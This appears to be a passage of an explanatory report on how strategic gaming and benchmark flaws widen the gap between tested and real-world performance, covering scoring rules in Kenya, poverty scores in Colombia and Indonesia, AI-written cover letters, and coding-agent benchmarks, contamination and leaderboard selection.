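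The exaggeration did little harm to the robust rules. It led the researchers to reduce the weight on easily gamed features more than necessary, but this lowered accuracy by only 8 cents in the weeks without incentives. The model also ranked the disclosed rules well from most to least accurate, so a designer could use it to choose between them. It no longer did so when the researchers removed the unpredictable differences in gaming ability from the model, so most of the benefit seems to come from allowing for uneven gaming.

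### Corrections and changing estimates

Published estimates of how much disclosure reduces performance have changed over the years. In 2020, using three traits, the researchers estimated a drop of 23% for the ordinary rules and about 8% for a switch to disclosed robust ones. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) reported drops of 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. The 2025 figures are 23% and 9.3%. Robust rules did better under disclosure in every version, but the size of the benefit depends on the choice of traits and method.

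The experiment also had technical problems. The researchers lost one of the final eight weeks to a server failure, and a coding error distorted their estimates of gaming ability until the last week. They later found cost estimates that fit the data better. According to their final model, the median robust rule they used still achieved 90% of the available improvement, so these mistakes probably mattered little.

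The researchers registered the experiment in September 2019 but named mean squared error as the main measure of performance only in January 2020, during the final stage. The following month they deleted a sentence that appeared to specify other measures. According to the 2020 paper, they did this before analysing the main results.

### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that make decisions about them. Companies object that disclosure encourages people to game the systems. The experiment partly supports this objection, since disclosing the ordinary rules made decisions much less accurate, but it also suggests that most of the loss is avoidable. *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), a summary from Columbia University's Center for Development Economics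 and Policy, describes the trade-off between transparency and performance as small in this setting.

An institution that plans to keep its formula secret might still prefer a robust rule, because the formula could leak. Suppose a rule that stays secret performs as it did in the weeks without incentives. The robust rule's error is then about 8 cents higher than the non-robust rule's if the formula stays secret, and 51 cents lower if it leaks. Its expected error is lower if the chance of a leak is above 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.511), or about 13%.

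Disclosing the rule to a few customers as a test is risky, since they may tell everyone else and the institution cannot take the information back. In their 2020 paper, Björkegren and colleagues point out that their method can estimate beforehand how much the institution would lose by disclosing the rule. Measuring how easily people change a behaviour reveals that the institution is interested in it, but not whether the rule uses it or how much weight it has. The institution could also measure behaviours it does not intend to use, to hide the important ones.

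In the experiment, this method predicted that moving to disclosed robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, and it rose by 9.3%. The researchers had checked their assumption about gaming ability against early results from the same stage, which makes the agreement less impressive.

Participants saw either the complete formula or nothing about it. A law might require lenders to disclose less, such as a list of the main features without their weights, and the experiment can't show how much gaming that would cause. It also can't show what would happen with a commercial score built from hundreds of features, which would be harder for people to understand but also harder for a lender to protect.

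Real borrowers might also behave differently from the participants. They have to repay what they receive, and some may consider it dishonest to manipulate a loan application, whereas the app openly invited people to earn money by resembling a high earner. But participants had only a week to respond to each challenge, while a professional fraudster can experiment for months. When participants enrolled, the researchers had them discuss ways to change their phone use, to make up for the short time.

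### Measuring costs without a large experiment

Collecting the data to estimate the costs took 19 weeks, and the final estimates cover 64 of the more than 1,000 features. In 2020 Björkegren and colleagues conceded that such an experiment is probably infeasible in many settings. A lender launching a new product would have to pay hundreds of people to distort their behaviour before it had earned anything from the scores.

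A lender could spread the measurement over its normal business by varying the rule slightly between applicants. To test this, Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated the costs many times, each time using one randomly chosen paid week per person. The averages of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original estimates. But a real lender would get only one such sample, and its estimates could be much less accurate than the average of many.

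The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. Their answers correlated only weakly, at 0.30, with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour, although the 2020 paper had reported 0.75. They rated making a call as only 1.4 times as hard to change as sending a text, while the measured ratio was about 14.

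Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income rule, using the survey's costs reduced the error from $3.876 to $3.644. Using the measured costs reduced it to $3.591, so the survey's costs gave about four-fifths of the benefit. Using the survey's costs gave no benefit for the reasoning test.

A simpler approach is to leave out the features that are easiest to game. When the researchers restricted lasso to the half of the features that were hardest to change, the simulated error of the disclosed income rule was $3.602, about one cent above the robust rule's. For the reasoning test, the error was $4.991, slightly worse than both the robust rule's $4.975 and the ordinary rule's $4.988. These simulations use the response model that overestimated gaming of the ordinary rules, so they probably exaggerate the benefit of any protection against gaming. The researchers also chose which features to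 exclude using their measurements of how hard each one was to change, and a lender relying on intuition might choose the wrong ones.

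## Gaming with real stakes: poverty scores and job applications

The app in Kenya openly invited people to game its formulas, whereas welfare offices and employers try to prevent gaming. Evidence of how much gaming ordinarily happens therefore has to come from real programmes and job markets. Their records rarely include the true values, so researchers have to infer manipulation from the traces it leaves.

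### Scores just below the cut-off in Colombia

In many poorer countries, most people work informally and the government has no record of their income. To decide who should get benefits, officials visit homes and ask about schooling, building materials, appliances and so on. A formula then turns the answers into a score that stands in for income, a method called a proxy-means test. Colombia began such a survey, the Census of the Poor, in 1994. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and an urban family with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality conducted its own interviews and processed the answers.

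*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found many people with scores just below the cut-off and far fewer just above it. Poverty doesn't change abruptly at 47, so honest data should have similar numbers on both sides. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest interviews would put 1,000 people in each of the three one-point bands on either side of the cut-off. Somebody lowers the scores of 400 people in each upper band, spreading them evenly over the lower bands. Each lower band now has 1,400 people and each upper band 600. An outsider can't tell which of the 4,200 people in the lower bands have false scores, but can estimate that about 1,200 do.

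This reasoning depends on honest scores forming a smooth curve, and Camacho and Conover checked that they would. They counted the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula had not created the cliff. They also applied the formula to ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, and those scores formed a smooth curve too. A recession in 1999 made many Colombians poorer, but that would have shifted the whole curve without creating a cliff at one score.

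The cliff appeared soon after local officials learned the formula, which the national planning agency explained to them in a presentation and a pamphlet some time after July 1997. A consistent jump at 47 first appeared in 1998, and it grew from then on. Local politicians had already been using the census in another way, by holding bursts of interviews before mayoral elections, because many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. This was strategic but not necessarily corrupt. The bursts stopped and the cliff appeared once voters understood that they needed a low score and officials knew how to produce one.

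Several clues suggest that officials were cheating, although households could also lie to interviewers, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the official scores, so the cheating was mostly in the answers rather than the final scores. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them were below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. They all had a score of 31, the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

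The size of the cliff also varied with local politics. In the six months before a mayoral election, it was larger where the previous election had been close, but not at other times. Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they could help their party or run for another office later. The cliff was slightly smaller in places with more community organizations or newspaper readers, who might have exposed the cheating. That evidence is weaker because those places may also differ in other ways.

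Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about 3 million people had false scores, a third of the number who should have qualified. They put the cost at about 7% of the health and social security budget. The suspiciously similar records account for only about a seventh of the 3 million, so the total is much less certain than that cheating took place. Some of the money may also have gone to people who were poor in ways the formula missed.

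A strategy-robust rule like those tested in Kenya would probably have helped little in Colombia, because an official entering the data can change any answer as easily as any other. Audits would be a better deterrent. Colombia instead introduced a new questionnaire in 2003, kept the new formula secret and limited interviews before elections in some municipalities. Bottia, Cardona and Medina, cited by Camacho and Conover, still documented manipulation by individuals in the second census.

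### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Even if a government keeps its formula secret, households hear the questions and can guess which answers make them look poor. They might lie or avoid buying things that would count against them. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested both possibilities in an experiment with the Indonesian government.

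In 2015 the government interviewed 25 million households to decide who should receive benefits. In some of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, interviewers asked whether households had a flat-screen television, while in the others they asked how many rooms households had. A second random draw decided which provinces got a question about mobile-phone SIM cards and which got one about modern toilets. Before the interviews, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would determine benefits, but they never published the formula.

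The census had asked about televisions in only some provinces, so the researchers used a separate national survey to measure lying. The survey covered about 300,000 households some six months later, included all four questions, and had no effect on anyone's benefits. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, households were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report owning one in the survey, a drop of 16%.

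Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures from a market research firm to find out whether people had stopped buying televisions or were only hiding them. Six months of sales add little to the number of televisions people already own, so sales would have had to fall by 62% for ownership to be 16% lower. They did not fall at all, and the data were precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 6%. The researchers conclude that misreporting accounts for at least 94% of the fall in reported ownership.

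The other three questions had no detectable effect. Households may have been more tempted to lie about televisions. The researchers calculated that if the government's formula had included the new items, hiding a television would have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the others. A television is also easier to hide than rooms, which interviewers can count as they walk through a house. But households could not have known the researchers' figures, and the final formula gave no weight to any of the four new questions, including the one people were gaming.

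In Kenya, people hardly gamed a formula they could not see. But people can guess without seeing a formula that a flat-screen television makes a household look richer. Secrecy therefore protects a feature only if people can't easily guess how it counts.

The effect on reported ownership had disappeared by March 2017. Without adjustments for earlier differences between districts, the 16% estimate is also not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. The incentive was small too, since the experiment added only two questions to a census that already covered dozens of household characteristics.

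Hiding a television makes a poverty score just as inaccurate as selling it would, but the household keeps the television. How easily the score can be gamed therefore depends on how hard it is to change the record. A designer who assumed that televisions are hard to game because they are expensive would give them too much weight. In 2020 Björkegren and colleagues cited both the Colombian and the Indonesian results as evidence of gaming. Neither quite fits their model, in which people go to some trouble to change their own behaviour, because in Colombia officials changed other people's records and in Indonesia people's behaviour stayed the same.

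### Cover letters before and after generative AI

Manipulation in Colombia rose sharply once officials learned the rule. In online hiring, applicants already knew what employers liked, but the effort needed to produce it changed. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short online jobs, between January 2021 and July 2024. Applicants there name a price and write a short letter. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the price.

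A letter tailored to the job used to help employers identify good workers because, like a degree in Spence's theory of signalling, it was easier for good workers to produce. Suppose a tailored letter raises an applicant's expected earnings by $1, and the effort of writing it costs a good worker 50 cents and a bad one $1.50. Only good workers will write such letters, so employers are right to favour applicants who send them. If software can produce the same letter for one cent, both kinds of worker will send one, and employers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

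To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant understood the goal of the task. The combined score ran from 0 to 18, and letters nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. The table compares the period before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the period from late March 2024, when the platform already had its own AI writing tool.

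| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a letter | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | 0 |

The last row covers only applicants who got the job, since nobody knows how the others would have done. The score used to predict which of them would finish the job with a five-star rating, but it no longer did. The time they spent applying still predicted success about as well as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letters. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores on average.

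A model trained in 2021 to choose workers by their cover letters could have passed a held-out test that year and still have been nearly useless by 2024. The arrival of language models was exogenous, since it would have happened whatever rule employers used, but applicants used them strategically because employers rewarded tailored letters. A designer who measured in 2021 how hard each feature was to fake would have found that tailoring took a lot of effort, and might have given it a large weight. A strategy-robust rule can therefore fail if technology makes a feature easier to change, even if the designer measured the effort correctly at the time.

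To estimate who gained and who lost, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Without informative letters, applicants have to compete on price, and able workers tend to have higher costs. Other visible facts, such as ratings, were a poor substitute because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

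Average pay fell by 5% in the simulation. Workers' total surplus, meaning their pay minus what the work and the applications cost them, fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent any effort on letters. Employers gained slightly, by less than 1%, because lower pay made up for worse work. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still placed some value on a tailored letter.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, updated November 2026), Cui, Dias and Ye studied the effects of the writing tool that Freelancer.com launched in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The fall began within a month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score instead, and its correlation with replies rose by 22%. That may favour established workers over newcomers.

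However, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or pay, although the simulation had predicted a fall in pay. This doesn't refute the simulation's main prediction, which is about who gets hired. Their data may also miss part of the effect, because it begins after ChatGPT's release and ends five months after the tool's launch.

Applicants who used AI did not clearly benefit either. Cui and colleagues found that access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, but the result was not robust. The tool improved tailoring most for workers whose earlier letters were least tailored. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. These applicants received no more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned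 that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

### Describing oneself to an AI

Applicants also change how they present themselves if they think an AI will assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. Most of the studies compared people who expected an AI assessor with people who expected a human one. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

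In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. Those who were simply describing themselves averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. So people adjusted their answers less than half as much for a human as for an AI.

The effect persisted when people had something to gain, though it was small. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, knowing that their answers would decide whether they could join a research pool. The ranks of the four analytical qualities typically added up to 18, an even balance, when people expected a human assessor, and to 16, slightly more analytical, when they expected an AI. The researchers also advertised an event planner job on the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants who expected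 an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human, although assignment to the two groups was not fully random.

People seem to do this because they believe that an AI values analysis more than intuition. When the researchers asked them to write down why an algorithm might also be able to consider emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human to assess them. They were responding to what they believed the rule was, and that belief might be wrong. Because many people share the same belief, their errors may not cancel out. A designer who knows only the rule's true weights therefore can't predict how people will respond.

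The effect was stronger among younger people and was not detectable above the age of about 62, so an employer couldn't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from everyone's score, and a fixed cut-off would tend to favour younger applicants. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would qualify when they expected an AI but not when they expected a human. They chose that threshold as an illustration, and some people would cross any threshold just by answering differently on two occasions. The studies did not follow anyone into a job, so they can't show whether employers would have chosen worse workers.

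### Who games and what they know

| Case | Who changes the record | What they know about the rule | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty score in Colombia | Mostly local officials | The formula and the cut-off | Data entry and the risk of exposure |
| Census in Indonesia | Households | The questions | A lie to an interviewer |
| Cover letters | Applicants | That employers like tailored letters | A minute or two of effort, or almost none with AI |
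| Assessment by AI | Applicants | A guess about what an AI values | A different answer on a form |

Only the Colombian officials knew the exact rule, and only they could place people just below a cut-off. In the other cases, knowing or guessing which direction was better was enough. This works less well against phone-based scoring, because people may not be able to guess the direction, and changing a feature means actually making calls or sending texts. Manipulation was easy in all four cases because it changed a record or a piece of text, not the underlying wealth or ability.

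None of these studies compared a trained model's error in a test with its error in use, so they don't show how much gaming adds to the deployment gap. The Indonesian census is the closest to machine learning, because governments usually calculate poverty scores with a formula fitted to survey data. People have the same reason to game a rule whether a computer or a committee wrote it, so people and officials should also manipulate features that are easy to change when a trained model uses them. They may do so less, however, because a score that combines hundreds of features is harder to understand than one based on about two dozen questions.

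Human readers also adapt in a way that a fixed model cannot. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month of the new tool's launch, but a model trained on earlier hiring decisions would have kept scoring them highly until someone retrained it. In their own research, Galdin and Silbert decided against scoring letters with a model trained on past successful applications, because what made a letter successful before ChatGPT depended on how hard letters were to write.

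## AI coding agents: benchmark scores and accepted work

Language models made cover letters easy to write, and they can now do much of the coding work that people wrote those letters to get. A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands with little supervision. Agents are far more capable than the flu and sepsis models, so their performance in use shows whether the deployment gap is only a weakness of older methods.

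### How tests grade a code change

For most of 2025 the standard measure of coding agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem that users or programmers reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and that somebody has since fixed. The agent receives the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, and submits a change. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other set passes on the old code and checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

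In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. Maintainers also care whether other people will be able to understand and extend the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, so a test of its output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go to the new place.

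### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the effect of these extra standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the tasks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

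The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them. Review is partly a matter of taste, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

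Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written. Others did not fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. So the gap comes partly from a stricter definition of success, as with the two definitions of sepsis, and partly from tests that miss real errors.

METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The merge rate seemed to be improving more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year. That difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted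 only models that led the field at their release, so there is little evidence that the gap was widening.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that demanded one particular solution. In one task, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In other tasks, the tests checked for things that the description had left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came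 from a change that had fixed three.

The audit, which did not cover the tasks that o3 solved reliably, found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated 5% to 10% in its guide *SWE-bench Verified*. If no model could solve the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which would leave almost no room to measure further progress.

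OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The likely reason is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions or answers during training. The tasks come from software projects whose code and fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. In one task, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the option from a later version of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of another task and its fix when given only the task's identification code. OpenAI found some recall of this kind in every model it probed.

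When a benchmark's problems are in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score is too high. Overly strict tests make scores too low by rejecting correct code. A buyer can't correct for both errors by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, because models differ in what they have memorized.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers who reviewed the tasks judged 249 of them broken, leaving 482. A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, so at least 105 of those must have been among the 249. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the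 model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that was missing from its instructions.

Even a flawless version of SWE-bench Verified would cover a narrow kind of work. Epoch AI describes it as mainly testing whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A company that uses an agent on its own private code gives it different inputs from those in the benchmark, a difference known as covariate shift.

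### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, responded by building maintainers' standards into the grading. For the first version of its FrontierCode benchmark, released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues had more than 20 maintainers write tasks for their own projects and spend over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers listed the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any of these requirements scores zero, and any other change earns points for further qualities such as readability.

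Several of the checks deal with problems that ordinary tests miss. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect the bug. It also checks that the agent has not changed unrelated files. A language model adapts the tests to the agent's code so that a correct solution isn't penalized for an unexpected function name. Another language model judges style. Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination.

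Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduces larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more mandatory requirements. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. If a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in a similar part of the code, the agent should fix both. Human programmers miss such things too. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the one the project merged.

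| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Models that had similar scores on the old version have very different scores on the new one. The weaker models may have been closer to the limit of their ability, or their makers may have trained them on tasks like those in the old version, but the scores alone can't show which. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

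FrontierCode is still a laboratory test, and Cognition sells its own coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". A convincing check would repeat METR's study and have maintainers who did not help write the requirements review the agents' changes blind.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

Agents mostly work alongside programmers, so a buyer also needs to know whether the agents save time. METR's first trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmers could use AI, which usually meant Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

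Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. The models of the time could solve around half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later wrote that its merge study made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes half an hour. If the work is usable half the time and the programmer otherwise starts again by hand, the average is 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes, so the agent saves no time. The average rises to 66 minutes if the work is usable only 40% of the time, and falls to 36 minutes if it is usable 90% of the time. As in the pooled experiments on people and AI, the benefit depends on how good the AI is and how efficiently the person can check its work.

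METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% |

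The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving will be only about 8%.

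METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Programmers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

One alternative it proposed was to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take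 part. But the pilot measures the newer model's benefit over the older one, not over having no AI. A single task with a measurable goal is also closer to a benchmark than to everyday maintenance work.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. By then, leading models were solving more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

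In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This rise is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks can extend beyond the laboratory, since models that kept improving on coding tests also became much better, within 13 months, at work that clients had paid for. The rise does not show that a benchmark score predicts how much of a buyer's work an agent can do. In 2025, agents solved 70% of coding tasks but completed only 2.5% of freelance projects, though it would have been badly wrong to conclude from the 2.5% that agents would be useless for years.

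Fable 5.2 is less than four points ahead of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0 but has nearly twice its score on the Remote Labor Index. The order is the same on both tests while the gap differs, which fits Hardt's observation that models' rankings carry over between datasets better than their accuracy does. The index is still a test with fixed instructions. A real client can answer questions, change the brief or ask for revisions, which could make an agent's job easier or harder.

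### When AI companies game the test

AI companies have a strong interest in high scores because customers use them to choose products. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examines Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

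Selective publication inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical models, and luck in the voting typically moves each rating about 10 points from its true value. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points too high.

The large companies also received more data about what voters ask and prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the leaderboard and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights received a combined 29.7%. The researchers also trained a model with and without such data. On a test built from similar questions, the share of comparisons it won rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% with them.

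The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that any company could submit several versions and that private testing helps companies find the version people like best. It said that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky rating. It also objected that the 112% came from a 500-question test judged by a language model, not from people's votes.

New votes would remove the effect of luck, provided the leaderboard rates the released model from scratch, but they would not remove the advantage of choosing or training a version to suit the leaderboard's voters. Whether that advantage is gaming depends on whether customers want the same things as those voters. The Llama 4 version that initially ranked second on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters.

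Goodhart's law applies here as it does to borrowers and welfare applicants. When borrowers game a scoring rule, it makes more errors in use than it did when tested, whereas an AI company that games a benchmark raises its product's test score without making the product worse. Contamination can also raise the score, since a company that trains on public code may pick up the answers by accident.

The remedies for this kind of gaming are private tasks, a public record of every version submitted, and ratings only for models that customers can use. A strategy-robust rule, which allows for how easily people can change each feature, would not help much. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, along with a second score that counts only the tasks that pass. Some outside auditing has begun.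 *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) announced in October that Epoch AI would review the quality of benchmarks, and the institute now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".
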